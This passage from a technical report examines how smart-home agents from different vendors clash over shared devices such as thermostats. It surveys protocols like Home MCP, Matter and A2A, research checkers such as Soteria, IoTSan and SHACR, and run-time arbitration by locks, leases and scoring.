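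Google's documentation warns that connecting an agent "can result in unexpected or even undesired behaviour", depending on the agent. Its release note for the same launch describes Home MCP as a way for personal agents to interact with a home "safely". These statements are compatible if safety means that only authorised agents gain access and the doors stay locked, but neither explains what will happen when two authorised agents send conflicting heating commands. On MCP servers in general, Google Cloud's *AI security and safety* adds that the actions available to agents can include irreversible changes; in a house, an agent could shrink a wool jumper by starting a hot wash.

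Probably few homes are affected for now. Early access covers subscribers to the $20-a-month Home Premium Advanced plan in the United States, in English. The owner has to create a project on Google's cloud service, enable the Home API, set up a consent screen and copy identifiers and secrets into the agent. Google suggests letting the agent do this, but when Constantin looked, the instructions for the agent still pointed to a test server.

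Other platforms offer similar connections. Homey, which makes a smart-home hub, has an MCP server for ChatGPT and Claude that it describes as being for "the brave". Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* documents a server whose tools can read information, control devices or manage Home Assistant itself. An owner can also connect Home Assistant's own agent to outside services such as web search.

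These servers add another link between the agent and the thermostat:

> resident → OpenClaw → Home MCP → Google Home → Matter → thermostat

The thermostat at the end of this chain receives a command from Google's controller. OpenClaw has no credentials on the thermostat, so the thermostat cannot distinguish OpenClaw's command from one that a resident spoke to Gemini. Matter can identify the controller that sent a message, but not the agent behind it. If the owner connects three agents to Home MCP, their commands still reach the thermostat from one sender. This also limits what Thermostat Suggestions could do, because applying a preference such as "people before automations" would require identifying whether a person or an automation was behind Google's message.

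### What one agent can see of another

Suppose one resident has asked Claude to keep the living room at 20 degrees for a baby, and another has asked OpenClaw to cut the electricity bill. Both agents use Home MCP. Claude sets the thermostat to 20 at seven o'clock, and OpenClaw sets it to 17 five minutes later. Claude can see from the thermostat that the setting has changed, but finding out who changed it is harder.

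Two event history records in Google's developer reference, *HistoryItem* and *DeviceHistoryItem*, have no separate field for the person or agent that gave a command. *HistoryItem* contains the identity and name of whatever generated the event, the event itself, a time, and identifiers for the event and the record. For an event from a device, *DeviceHistoryItem* adds the room, the home and the type of device. If an agent changes a thermostat's setting, the "entity that generated the event" is still the thermostat.

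This reference covers the Home APIs, Google's tools for app developers, and doesn't establish what Home MCP returns. The event inside the record might also sometimes include more detail. But an installer shouldn't assume Claude can find OpenClaw's name in the history.

If the name of whoever changed the thermostat is missing, Claude has only two records, a target of 20 degrees and then a target of 17. The best response depends on the cause. If the baby's father turned the dial because the room was stuffy, Claude should leave the setting alone. If OpenClaw was saving money and had no information about the baby, Claude has good reason to restore the 20 degrees or ask the residents. A language model may guess at the cause, and OpenClaw will have the same problem when the target goes back up.

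Intentions are even less visible. OpenClaw may plan to lower the heating every evening at 7:05, but that plan is stored in its own instructions or memory, and a history contains only what has already happened. MCP defines the exchange between one agent and one server, so it doesn't give two agents that use the same server a channel to each other. The owner could devise a workaround, such as connecting both agents to a shared calendar and telling them to leave notes and look for them there.

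Matter 1.6 gives security sensors a standard way to report past events. A heating agent could use this to check whether somebody had opened a window. Montenegro and colleagues also describe a provisional feature, Ambient Sensing, that supplies information about the surroundings in a home. Both features help agents agree on the condition of the house, but neither records which agent did what.

### Several assistants in one speaker

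Amazon faced a smaller version of this problem when companies wanted to put more than one voice assistant in the same speaker. In 2019 it launched the Voice Interoperability Initiative with more than 30 other companies, but Google and Apple did not join at launch. The members' guidance, Amazon's *VII Design Guide*, covers products where several assistants listen at once, each for its own name or "wake word".

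The guide says product makers should make sure customers know which assistant they are talking to. If assistants share data, it says customers should be told and be able to consent. It also lists conflicting behaviour as something to avoid, making it one of the few industry documents to address clashes between agents directly.

Its most useful idea for this problem is the universal device command. Stopping a timer, like changing the volume, counts as a control of the speaker and is available through every compatible assistant. A customer can therefore start a timer with one assistant and tell another to stop it when it rings. The speaker's maker tracks what is running and gives both assistants the same controls, so they don't have to negotiate.

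In effect, the latest command overrides earlier ones, as it does on the thermostat. This works well here because a person in the kitchen gives each command and can hear the result. An energy manager that lowers the heating while everybody is asleep has nobody to correct it. The guide also covers only several assistants on a single device, so it would not help with an Echo and a Google speaker in the same room.

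It is unclear whether Amazon still maintains the guide. Its undated introduction quotes Jeff Bezos as Amazon's chief executive, a post he left in July 2021, so nobody seems to have updated it in more than five years. This doesn't prove that the initiative has ended. A vendor can still borrow the guide's ideas but should not expect other companies' new assistants to follow them.

### Messages from agent to agent

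Agent2Agent (A2A) is a standard designed to let agents find one another, exchange messages and hand over tasks. Google released it in April 2025 and two months later handed it to the Linux Foundation, which hosts shared software projects. Each agent publishes an "agent card", a file that lists its name, skills and address and explains how to sign in. Another agent can then send it a task, follow the task's progress and answer questions about it.

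In the living room, the energy manager could use A2A before touching the thermostat.

1. It reads the voice assistant's agent card and finds a skill for coordinating the heating.
2. It sends a task: "Hold the living room at 17 degrees from 19:05 to 21:00 to avoid peak prices."
3. The voice assistant replies that a resident asked for 20 degrees five minutes ago, and that it needs a decision.
4. The energy manager proposes to delay the washing machine instead, and the assistant accepts.

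This exchange contains almost everything the thermostat never received: who wants the change, why, for how long, and what alternative would be acceptable. But A2A supplies only the message format and task tracking. Both vendors would have to build the heating skill and agree on what its messages mean. A2A has no household vocabulary, no ranking of agents, and no way to keep the thermostat setting from changing while the agents exchange messages. It also lets agents cooperate without revealing their internal plans or memory. This suits competing companies, but it keeps an agent's intentions private unless its vendor decides to share them.

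An agreement also doesn't bind agents outside the conversation. If the heat-pump controller doesn't use A2A, it can set the thermostat to 19 while the other two agents are still exchanging messages about it.

As of December 2026, there is no well-known example of household products from different vendors using A2A with each other. Google, Home Assistant and Homey have all focused on MCP servers, which is understandable because a company can publish one alone and its customers benefit the same day. But an A2A connection between a heat pump and a car charger is useless until a second company, possibly a competitor, builds the other end.

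### The protocols against the needs

The table below compares the protocols on seven features that would help agents avoid clashes. Shared state means agents can read the same current information. Notice of override means an agent learns when another agent has replaced its setting. Loop protection is a rule that stops agents from correcting each other forever. "Partly" marks a feature that covers only some devices or cases. The Home MCP column is based on Google's public material.

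Google's platform has one relevant limit on repetition. Since July 2025, developers have been able to cap the number of times an automation runs. The cap applies to automations built with Google's tools, not to an outside agent that keeps sending new commands.

| Need | Matter commands and permissions | Joint Fabric | Thermostat Suggestions | Home MCP | Voice Interoperability guidance | A2A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
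| Shared state | Yes, for device settings and readings | Yes, with a common set of devices | Partly: thermostats only | Yes, within one Google Home | Partly: functions of one device | Only what agents send each other |
| Identity of the commanding agent | Partly: the device can identify the controller, but not an agent behind it | As Matter | No rule announced | Partly: each agent signs in, but the published history fields don't name it | Partly: the customer should know which assistant is responding | Yes, between the agents in the exchange |
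| Stated intent | No | No | Partly: a preset and a time limit | No standard field known | No | Possible, in the agents' own words |
| Priority | No | No | Partly: the user's preferences | No rule announced | No | No |
| Locking | Partly: thermostat presets and schedules during an edit | As Matter | No | None announced | No | No |
| Notice of override | Partly: the new value, without the agent's name | As Matter | Partly: an explanation when the thermostat refuses | Partly: by checking the state or history | No | Possible, if agents choose to send it |
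| Loop protection | No | No | No general rule | None announced | No | No |

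## Checking for clashes before an agent is installed

After making an inventory of the house, an installer still has to find out which entries will cause problems. This is easiest to do before installing the new agent, using descriptions of what each agent does. Telephone engineers called this offline detection.

The benchmark that Cameron, Griffeth and colleagues published in 1993 catalogued known interactions between telephone features by cause and by how many subscribers and parts of the network they involved. Engineers could compare a new feature with the catalogue, and researchers could test whether a new detection program found the cases in it, but it contained only interactions that somebody had already noticed.

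To find new clashes, researchers wrote each feature as a formal model, which lists the states the feature can be in and the events that move it between them. A computer then searched the combinations. The feature-interaction workshops of 1998 and 2000 held contests in which teams ran their tools on a shared set of feature descriptions.

Manual review could not keep up because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of features. Griffeth's eight features made 28 pairs, but a hundred features make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. The reviewer also has to consider the order of events within each group.

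*A Method for Model Checking Feature Interactions* (2015), by Pedersen, Le Guilly and colleagues, adapts this approach for a company about to equip a particular home. There are too many products to check every combination in advance, but the company needs to check only the combination it will install. If it finds a clash, it can adjust a product and check again.

Their method describes each agent *i* by its requirements R*ᵢ*, its assumptions about the home W*ᵢ* and its specification S*ᵢ*. The agent works alone if

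> S*ᵢ*, W*ᵢ* ⊢ R*ᵢ*

which means that the specification, given the assumptions, is enough to guarantee the requirements. The house works if all the specifications and assumptions together guarantee all the requirements:

> S₁ ∧ … ∧ Sₙ, W₁ ∧ … ∧ Wₙ ⊢ R₁ ∧ … ∧ Rₙ

The agents clash if each agent passes the first test but the house fails the second. Often, one of the assumptions in W no longer holds, as with the burglar alarm in the holiday story.

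Pedersen and colleagues demonstrate the method on a single room with heating, cooling, an automatic window and an alarm. They allow only the seven whole-degree temperatures from 18 to 24 degrees. They write 14 requirements, including that the alarm never sounds without a burglar and that the room always gets back to 19 degrees after falling below it. A model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach, then looks for any way to break a requirement.

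### Three rules from three vendors

Marghalani and colleagues give an example with only three rules. Suppose each rule belongs to a different vendor's product, and the owners have gone to work.

| Product | Trigger | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum | It is 11:00 | None | Clean the whole flat |
| Presence service | The hall sensor detects movement | None | Record that somebody is home |
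| Door lock | The record changes to "somebody is home" | It is daytime | Unlock the front door |

The first step is to extract the rules into this form, and the second is to model the devices and the environment. The model of this home needs six yes-or-no facts: whether the vacuum is running, whether anything is moving in the hall, whether the record shows somebody at home, whether anybody really is at home, whether it is daytime and whether the door is locked. These allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations. The model must also include the link between a running vacuum and the movement it causes in the hall, which appears in none of the rules.

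The installer then writes a requirement, for example that the door is never unlocked while nobody is home. The search starts with an empty flat, a locked door and an idle vacuum.

1. At 11:00 the vacuum starts.
2. It passes through the hall, and the sensor detects movement.
3. The presence service records that somebody is home.
4. It is daytime, so the lock opens the front door.

The last state breaks the requirement. The program outputs the whole sequence, called a counterexample, so the installer can see which rule to change. One fix is to make the lock also check that a resident's phone is nearby. The installer would make that change in the model and run the search again, because the new condition might keep somebody out.

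The result of the check depends on small details. If the vacuum ran at midnight, the lock's daytime condition would block the last step, and a checker that ignored conditions would give a false alarm. If the model left out the link between the vacuum and the hall sensor, a checker that follows only listed links would miss the chain from the vacuum to the door.

### What the checkers found in published apps

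Several research groups built checkers of this kind between 2018 and 2020. Most analysed apps for SmartThings, Samsung's smart-home platform, because anybody could read the apps' source code. An app here is a small program containing one or more rules.

*Soteria* (Celik, McDaniel and Tan, 2018) describes a program that turns each app's code into a model of its possible states, the events that can occur, and the state that follows each event. To check several apps together, the program combines their states, counting shared devices once. Even one app can have thousands of states, since a thermostat with 45 settings and a power meter with 100 levels have 4,500 combinations. Soteria reduces this number by distinguishing only the values that matter to the code. If an app only ever sets the thermostat to 68°F, the temperature needs two states, "68" and "anything else".

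Celik and colleagues used Soteria to check 65 apps against 35 requirements. Nine apps broke a requirement on their own. They also checked 28 groups of apps. Three of these groups, containing 17 apps in total, broke 11 requirements that the apps had not broken on their own. A manual check of the code confirmed all these violations. In a separate set of 17 deliberately flawed apps, Soteria found 17 of 20 known violations and gave one false warning.

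In one example, a smoke alarm app opens a water valve to feed the sprinklers, and a leak detector app closes the valve when it senses water. In a fire, the leak detector app shuts off the sprinklers and the house burns, even though each app is working as intended.

A confirmed violation may still be what somebody wants. Celik and colleagues asked about the single-app violations on the SmartThings forum and got eight replies. One app had broken a requirement by sounding an alarm when a flood sensor was dry. A user explained that he relied on this alarm to know when to water his Christmas tree. Even after a checker proves that an app breaks a requirement, somebody has to decide whether the requirement suits the home.

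*IoTSan* (2018) reports a larger test of 150 SmartThings apps, which the researchers configured themselves in six groups of 25. The program found 38 violations of 11 requirements, including a front door that could unlock while people slept. To see what ordinary users might do, the researchers asked seven student volunteers to each configure ten groups of about five apps as if for their own homes. The 70 configurations contained 97 violations, and in 21 of them the heater and the air conditioner could run together. The study gives no false-alarm rate for either count, and its search includes sequences of events that are unlikely in a real house.

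The IoTSan team also measured how quickly the search time grows as event sequences get longer. For five related apps and ten devices, checking every sequence of six sensor events took less than 7 seconds on a laptop. Checking sequences of ten events took almost six hours, and sequences of eleven took more than 23 hours. The program could handle about 30 apps, which the researchers thought was more than most users would have.

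These times depend on IoTSan's assumption that the apps finish responding to one event before the next arrives. Without it, a test of four events with only two apps and seven devices was still running after a week. Checks using the assumption missed nothing in the small systems that the researchers tested both with and without it, but the assumption leaves out the delays that make commands cross in a real house.

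*Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes* (Chi, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) introduced HomeGuard, which compares rules two at a time. HomeGuard found 663 violations in 146 SmartThings apps, according to *A Survey of Analysis Methods for Security and Safety verification in IoT* (2022). The team later connected 18 of the apps to 24 real devices and tried a selection of the predicted clashes, all but one of which occurred. In the exception, one app was supposed to change a condition before another app checked it, but the platform did the check first. The trials took place on a test bed rather than in an occupied home, and they were too selective to give a false-alarm rate for all 663 violations.

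IoTMon, also from 2018, focuses on chains that pass through the environment. *A Survey on Conflict Detection in IoT-based Smart Homes* (2023) describes it as a graph-based search for such chains among SmartThings apps. Other researchers have had difficulty building on it because the part that reads app code is public but the part that identifies physical links is not.

For the 2019 paper *Charting the Attack Surface of Trigger-Action IoT Platforms*, Wang, Datta and colleagues downloaded descriptions of 315,393 applets, the rules that people publish on IFTTT, a web service that connects devices and online services. Nobody outside IFTTT could see which applets ran together in a home, so the researchers created sets of 2 to 60 applets to represent homes, choosing popular applets more often. Their program, iRuler, found at least one possible problem in 66% of these sets.

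The most common problem behind that figure was two rules doing the same thing, which is often harmless. When the researchers instead treated each author's published applets as one home and left out duplicates, about one in five authors with at least ten applets had a problem. Some problems were serious, though. In one case, a rule armed a burglar alarm at 10:00 every morning and kept it armed until the owner's phone connected to the home Wi-Fi, but another rule switched the Wi-Fi off at 9:55. An owner who stayed at home would be locked in with an armed alarm.

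In *Scalable Analysis of Interaction Threats in IoT Systems*, Alhanahnah, Stevens and Bagheri (2020) used their program, IoTCom, to check a combined set of 3,732 SmartThings apps and IFTTT applets, divided at random into 622 groups of six. It reported 2,883 violations. The researchers then read the code for 30 of the groups. IoTCom had found 95% of the violations they identified by hand, but only 48% of its warnings were correct. Some of the false warnings arose because IFTTT used one identifier for several functions of an Android phone, so IoTCom treated a Wi-Fi connection and a volume change as the same thing.

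An installer could tolerate a short list of warnings for one house even if half of them are wrong. But a resident who gets warnings this unreliable after every purchase will probably start ignoring them.

IoTCom can follow physical links, and Alhanahnah and colleagues report that Soteria and IoTSan cannot. The IoTSan researchers had argued that their search covered physical effects implicitly because it tries every sensor event. In the vacuum example, such a search could reach the unlocked door by assuming movement in the hall, but it would not identify the vacuum as the cause. IoTSan missed the problem in two of the three test groups with physical links that Alhanahnah and colleagues wrote, and it crashed on the third. They wrote those groups to test a feature of their own program, so the comparison favours IoTCom.

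Later work addresses some of these gaps. *TAPInspector* (2021) also accounts for timing, including rules that run at the same moment and devices that respond late. It identifies nine further types of interaction and confirms them on two commercial platforms. *Detecting and Handling IoT Interaction Threats in Multi-Platform Multi-Control-Channel Smart Homes* (Chi, Zeng and Du, 2023) extends detection to homes with several platforms and evaluates its system in two real homes.

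The five counts above, from 65 apps to 315,393 applets, all come from published rules that researchers or volunteers grouped together. They show that independently written rules often can clash. They can't be used to calculate how often rules clash in real homes, because a random group may contain rules that no household would install together, and a real household may have private rules that no researcher has seen.

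### A language model with a map of the home

The SHACR system of Marghalani and colleagues (2026) uses a language model to look for clashes, drawing on the map of rooms, devices and physical effects described earlier. The system retrieves the part of the map that covers one apartment and prompts the model to identify which pairs of rules conflict and explain why. The model then proposes a repair, such as an extra condition on a rule, which the resident approves or rejects.

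The researchers tested it on 203 rules in 70 simulated apartments. They took the rules from public SmartThings and Home Assistant material and adapted them to fit the building. They labeled 88 of the rules as involved in a conflict and the other 115 as not.

With the map, the model found 70 of the 88 conflicts and wrongly flagged 20 of the other cases. With only the text of the rules, the same model found 42 and wrongly flagged 14. One would expect the model to miss more conflicts without the map if the text gives no hint that a vacuum can set off a hall sensor.

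Adding seven worked examples to the instructions raised the result to 79 of 88, with no false alarms. Marghalani and colleagues warn that the absence of false alarms is probably optimistic, because they chose four of the examples to correct the kinds of false alarm seen in the first run and then tested on the same 203 rules. The model without the map gained much less from the same examples.

Conflicts that pass through an environment variable remained the hardest to find. Before the examples were added, SHACR found only 16 of 31. The model was Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025. Newer models may be better at judging whether an effect is unwanted, but they would still depend on an accurate map. The misses were concentrated in apartments with long environmental chains, and the researchers think the main way to improve is to record environment variables more completely.

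The test apartments also averaged only about three rules each. A home with six agents and fifty routines would have far more pairs of routines to check, and more chances for a chain to run through three or four routines.

The evaluation did not score the repairs. After the resident approves one, SHACR checks whether the two rules still send contradictory commands to a shared device. This check suits clashes such as a heater receiving "on" and "off" together. But the vacuum and the door lock never sent contradictory commands to the same device, so a repair to their clash could pass without fixing anything. The check also covers only the original two rules, and a new condition could interfere with a third rule.

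### Rules that outsiders cannot read

All of these methods need someone to supply the rules each agent follows. SmartThings apps were unusually convenient because researchers could download their code, but Samsung has since retired the platform that ran them. A heat-pump company that makes its decisions on its own servers has no such code for researchers to download. It also has a strong reason to keep its rules secret, because competitors would like to see how it saves electricity.

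Wang and colleagues had this problem with IFTTT, where even the extra conditions on published applets were hidden. They used a language-processing program to predict, from the short public descriptions, which actions could set off which triggers. Assuming that every action of a service could set off every trigger of the same service produced 6,637 links, most of them false. The program removed 72% of the false links but also 9% of the real ones.

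*CP-IoT*, a 2024 system, more closely captures what the products actually do. It reads automation rules from the pages of each platform's app and learns to recognise events from patterns in the home's network traffic. An installer could use this approach without the vendor's help, but only once the product is running in a home.

Neither approach works for a language-model agent that decides afresh each time. Suppose a resident tells an assistant to keep the living room pleasant. On Monday it lowers the blinds, on Tuesday it starts the heat pump, and on Wednesday it does both because a guest is coming. A record of those three days shows what the agent did, but a checker can't extract a fixed rule from it because the agent wasn't following one. A vendor's update can also change the agent's choices, even if the resident's instructions stay the same.

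### Publishing limits instead of rules

One proposal is for vendors to publish the limits on what their agents may do while keeping private how the agents choose. A heat-pump company might state that its controller may lower the blinds between 10:00 and 18:00, never moves them while the burglar alarm is armed, and never draws more than 2 kilowatts. The check would work the same way whether a rule or a language model made the choices.

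The checker would assume that the agent could take any permitted action at any moment. Pedersen and colleagues treated the automatic window in their model room this way, letting it open at any time without modelling the reasons. If a search on that basis finds no way to break a requirement, no choice of permitted actions can break it, provided that the model of the home is accurate and the agent keeps to its limits.

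This would work well for some clashes. The promise about the armed alarm rules out the false burglary in the holiday story, and neither company has to reveal any code. Power limits are just as simple to use, because the installer can add them up and compare the total with what the supply can deliver.

The drawback is false alarms, because the checker must account for many actions that the agent would never choose. Soteria's one false warning arose this way. The app selected which function to call while it was running, so Soteria treated every function as possible, including one that silenced a smoke alarm. The problem is much worse with a general assistant. An outside agent connected through Google's Home MCP is allowed to do almost anything except unlock a door. If that were its published limit, the checker would flag nearly every row of the inventory, and the installer would learn very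 little.

Limits of this kind also can't guarantee that anything useful happens. If the energy manager may switch off the heat pump, nothing in the limits stops it from doing so all winter, so the checker could never prove that a cold room gets back to 19 degrees. The vendor would have to add a commitment, such as never keeping the heat pump off for more than 30 minutes in any two hours. A car charger would need a similar commitment to finish charging by the departure time.

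The check would still be needed even if each agent's permissions were tightly limited. Chi and colleagues found in 2018 that apps can interfere with one another even when each has only the permissions it needs. For example, a leak detector needs permission to close the water valve, but closing the valve also stops the sprinklers.

The limits also have to be enforced. Instructing a language model to leave the blinds alone is weak protection, because the model may not follow the instruction. Ordinary software between the model and the blinds can reject the command every time. In SHACR, for example, only one of the special-purpose tools can change the stored rules, and that tool requires the resident's approval. Matter's permission lists are a cruder barrier, because they can stop a controller from operating the blinds at all but can't express conditions such as "only before six" or "not while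 the alarm is armed".

It seems worth asking vendors to publish limits on their agents' actions, starting with the few that could do serious harm, such as closing a water valve or cutting power to a camera. A vendor could state these limits precisely without revealing much about its product, and an installer could repeat the check whenever an update changed them. But none of the studies above tried this with agents from competing vendors, so it is unclear whether limits that leave an assistant useful would also be strict enough to keep the list of warnings short.

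## Deciding which agent yields while the home is running

No check before installation will catch every clash. Those that get through require arbitration, which means deciding, while the home is running, which of several incompatible requests to carry out.

Take the living-room thermostat again. At seven o'clock a resident asks the voice assistant for 20 degrees, and five minutes later the energy manager requests 17 to avoid peak prices. There are at least seven ways to settle this conflict.

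| Method | Result at the thermostat | What it needs from vendors | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest command wins | 17 degrees, until somebody sends another command | Nothing | The result depends on timing, and two persistent agents can keep overriding each other |
| Fixed priority | 20, if the residents rank the assistant first | An identity for each agent, and acceptance of one ranking | The top agent wins even when its request is trivial |
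| Lock | 20, until the assistant releases the thermostat | Agents that request locks and release them | An agent that crashes may never release its lock |
| Lease | 20, until a set time | The same as for a lock, plus renewals and clocks that agree | A short lease runs out halfway through a task, and a long one is little better than a lock |
| Scoring | Whatever the higher-scoring agent requested | A record of each agent's past commands, and an agreed formula | Tiny differences decide the result, and vendors can tune their agents to the formula |
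| Negotiation | Perhaps 20, with the washing machine delayed | Agents that can make and judge offers in shared terms | It takes time and may end without agreement |
| Asking the resident | Whatever the resident chooses | An explanation of each request that a person can understand | Nobody answers, or two residents disagree |

Only the first method needs nothing from vendors, which is probably why it is so common. Neither Matter nor MCP ranks the agents that send commands.

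When two agents disagree over three degrees of heating in the evening, asking the resident is often the safest choice. But somebody has to be awake to answer, and the device needs a rule for what to do in the meantime. If the agents ask about every small clash, residents will probably start tapping "yes" without reading the question.

### Locks that allow one direction

An ordinary lock is too strict for a home, because a heater that locked a room's temperature would prevent a second heater from helping to warm it. In their 2003 paper on the blinds and the burglar alarm, Kolberg and colleagues proposed a lock that lets devices share an environment variable as long as they change it in the same direction.

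A service first requests exclusive or shared access to a device. The device then needs access to every variable it changes, under one of four codes.

- **NS** (not shared): no other device may change the variable.
- **S+**: other devices may change it too, provided they raise it.
- **S−**: other devices may change it too, provided they lower it.
- **S±**: the direction is unknown or makes no sense, as with movement. Other devices may join on the same terms.

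Two requests for one variable are compatible only if they carry the same shared code, and a device runs only if it gains access to everything it needs. In a cold room with two heaters and an air conditioner, the scheme works like this:

1. The first heater requests the temperature variable with S+. No other device holds it, so the heater starts.
2. The second heater also requests S+. The codes match, so it starts too.
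3. The air conditioner requests S−. The codes differ, so it stays off.

A window's code depends on the weather. On a hot day an open window warms the room, so the window is coded S+ and can't open while the air conditioner holds the temperature with S−. Services can also share a device. A communications service may display a message about a phone call on a television that the entertainment service is using, because both services requested shared access.

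The same rules prevent the false alarm in the holiday story. When the owner arms the alarm, its control panel takes the movement variable with NS, since any movement could mean a burglar. Later the climate service tries to lower the blinds. It gains access to the blinds and the temperature variable, but lowering them also requires access to the movement variable with S±. The alarm already holds that variable exclusively, so the blinds stay where they are.

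This works only if the alarm takes the movement variable first. If the climate service is already using the blinds, it holds the variable and the alarm can't take it. Kolberg and colleagues thought this was the wrong result, since a perfectly air-conditioned home is little use after a burglary. They gave each service a different priority number, from 1 for power control and 2 for climate up to 5 for security. When security requests movement, climate control has to give it up, and the blinds stop. The researchers expected the service provider to set the ranking for the user, which is awkward in a house with six providers.

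### What Wilson found by building it

Wilson implemented the scheme as a manager program on a home gateway, the central box that ran the services. The manager intercepted every command to a device, looked up the device's effects in a database and tried to set the locks. If that failed, it compared priorities. It then forwarded or rejected the command.

Wilson's thesis reports the right result in 9 of 11 scenarios. In one failure, two opposing devices got stuck in a loop, because a device releases its locks when it switches off and the other can then take them. In the other failure, the system refused to run a humidifier beside a heater, a problem that the later work on side effects corrected.

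The trials also changed the role of priorities. Wilson found that "first come, first served" was good enough for everything except safety services, so only two services had a rank, and the carbon monoxide detector ranked above the burglar alarm. If the gas reaches a dangerous level while the alarm is armed, the detector's service can open a window, and the alarm can't close it. Wilson admits that some owners might prefer the opposite order. An empty house is safer with its windows shut, unless a dog is inside and could be poisoned by the gas.

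Giving a whole service one priority number is crude, though. Wilson's security service used the same rank for detecting burglars and for making an empty house look lived-in. In one scenario, it has closed the blinds for the second purpose, and the climate service can't open them to let the sun warm the house. Detecting burglars should probably take priority over free heat, but it is much less clear that making the house look lived-in should. Ranking requests by purpose would help, but each vendor would then have to state its agent's purpose honestly.

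Wilson, Magill and Kolberg, in *An Online Approach for the Service Interaction Problem in Home Automation*, also report that the manager stopped a power-saving service from switching off the alarm's sensors. This shows that run-time locks can prevent a missed trigger when the manager can connect the command with the sensor. The case is similar to the one in the inventory where the energy manager cuts the power to the security camera.

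Checking every command added a delay. Wilson reports that switching on a lamp took 1.5 seconds without the manager and 2.7 seconds with it, while the earlier paper put the difference at less than a second. Either delay would annoy someone waiting for a light, but Wilson hadn't yet tried obvious improvements such as storing recent database results, and hardware is much faster now.

A more lasting weakness is that the manager doesn't tell a service when it refuses a command. Wilson and colleagues explain that it discards the command and writes an entry in its own log. This let them use services that weren't designed to work with the manager, but a climate service may act as if the window had opened, or send the command again. Vendors would have to give their services a way to receive refusals, which Matter's Thermostat Suggestions now provides for one kind of device.

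### What telephone networks had that homes lack

Telephone engineers had been arbitrating between features during calls for years. One approach was a feature manager, a program in the network that monitored each call and intervened when features interacted. Wilson describes an early version from 1992 that looked up pairs of features in a table, so engineers had to check every new feature against all the existing ones before adding it.

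Marples and Magill later built a manager that needed no advance information about the features. If two or more features responded to the same event, the manager treated this as an interaction, rolled back their responses and looked for an acceptable combination to commit. A person still did most of the choosing. Reiff-Marganiec, with features from outside companies in mind, automated the choice in the thesis *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions in Evolving Telecommunications Systems*.

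The other approach was negotiation. In *A Negotiation Protocol for a Telecommunications Service Provisioning Environment*, Griffeth and Velthuijsen give every user and provider an agent that represents their preferences. Suppose a caller has an unlisted number and the person they are calling has a feature that displays callers' numbers. A priority rule can satisfy only one of them. But if the caller objects only to revealing the number, and the other person only wants to know who is calling, the agents can agree to display the caller's name.

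To find such a compromise, the agents use a shared hierarchy of goals, in which each high-level goal lists the operations that could achieve it. An agent that can't accept a proposal finds the goal above it in the hierarchy, searches for another way to achieve that goal, and sends this back as a counter-proposal. A neutral negotiator passes the messages along and checks that the talks are making progress. Griffeth and Velthuijsen decided against an arbitrator with access to everyone's full preferences, because the parties might not want to share them.

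Negotiation using a hierarchy of goals suits the thermostat well. The energy manager requests 17 degrees to use less power at peak times, and delaying the washing machine would also achieve that. But the heating, charging and laundry companies would first have to agree on a hierarchy that contains both options. Wilson objects that the designers must already know the interaction and its solution before the agents can negotiate one. A language model might find an option that nobody had written down, which weakens this objection, but it might also guess badly.

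These methods depended on properties of the telephone network that a house doesn't have. A manager could observe the messages through which features interacted, and could clear everything at the end of each call. A house has no equivalent of the end of a call, so Wilson used a lock that lasts until the service switches the device off, which for an alarm could be two weeks. Rollback is even harder, because a telephone manager can withdraw a response before anybody hears a ringing tone, but a program can't undo a siren that has already sounded, and raising the blinds again only creates more movement.

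Griffeth and Velthuijsen also assumed that all the services ran on a standard platform, and admitted that existing networks didn't have one. Matter provides part of such a platform for homes, but it has no standard list of the goals behind its commands.

### Leases that expire

HearthNet, the system of language-model home agents mentioned earlier, deals with locks that an agent never releases. Zhan, Haddadi and colleagues describe four agents on separate machines. A root agent takes requests from the user. One manager agent controls lights, heating and media players through Home Assistant. Another runs on an Android phone and operates apps for devices that can't be controlled any other way. The fourth agent keeps a shared record of events and issues no commands.

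The managers can propose actions but can't carry them out alone. A command goes through four steps.

1. The agent reads the current state of the home from the shared record.
2. A manager proposes a specific action, such as dimming the living-room lamps to 40%.
3. The root agent checks the proposal against the latest record, the user's wishes and a written policy. If it approves, it issues a lease.
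4. The manager sends the command with the lease, and the fourth agent records the result.

The lease specifies the manager, the device, the permitted action and range, the version of the record behind the approval, and an expiry time. A small program in front of each device, called an adapter, rejects any command whose lease is missing, expired, based on an outdated record, or too narrow to cover the command. A language model decides which manager should win, and ordinary software checks that the winner's lease is still valid. If a manager crashes, its lease expires at the set time.

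In the live conflict test, a user said they were working from home, and the system set the lights accordingly. A scheduled evening routine then tried to dim them to 20%. In all five runs, the root agent kept the lights as they were, on the grounds that a schedule shouldn't override an explicit request. The system also rejected all five outdated commands and all five expired or invalid leases, and refused nothing that it should have allowed.

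Five runs are very few. A system that got this wrong a quarter of the time would still have about a 24% chance of five successes in a row (0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24). Every run also used the same conflict, so the tests show that the mechanism works on real lights and speakers but give little evidence of how well the root agent would judge other disputes. The researchers acknowledge that they used one test site, four agents and about ten devices, and that none of the agents tried to cheat.

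Checking a lease took less than a hundredth of a millisecond in at least 95% of cases. The language models were much slower, taking one to five seconds for each agent in the chain. The median time to carry out a spoken-style request was eight seconds, which is fine for preparing a room for work but too slow for a light switch.

### Deciding by score

*S5-SHB Agent* (Rangila, Siriweera and colleagues, 2026) combines several methods from the table. The system has ten agents, including separate ones for safety, health, security, privacy, energy and climate. When two agents send different commands to one device, the dispute goes through up to four stages.

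1. If one command comes from the safety agent, it wins.
2. Otherwise a language model chooses, using the sensor readings, the residents' preferences and the agents' priorities.
3. If the language model fails to give an answer, a formula scores each agent.
4. If scoring fails too, the agent with the higher priority wins.

The score depends on an agent's acceptance rate *r* (the share of its past decisions that the system accepted), its conflict rate *c* and its priority π:

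> score = 0.6 × *r* × (1 − 0.5 × *c*) + 0.4 × π

Suppose the security agent is keeping a lamp on to make the house look lived-in, and the energy agent tries to switch it off. The priorities below are the system's defaults, and the two rates are invented.

| Agent | Acceptance rate | Conflict rate | Priority | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.726 |
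| Security | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.719 |

The lamp goes off, even though security has the higher priority. The security agent would have won the same dispute at the fourth stage. The result depends on which part of the software is working, and an owner would struggle to understand why the lamp behaved differently on two nights.

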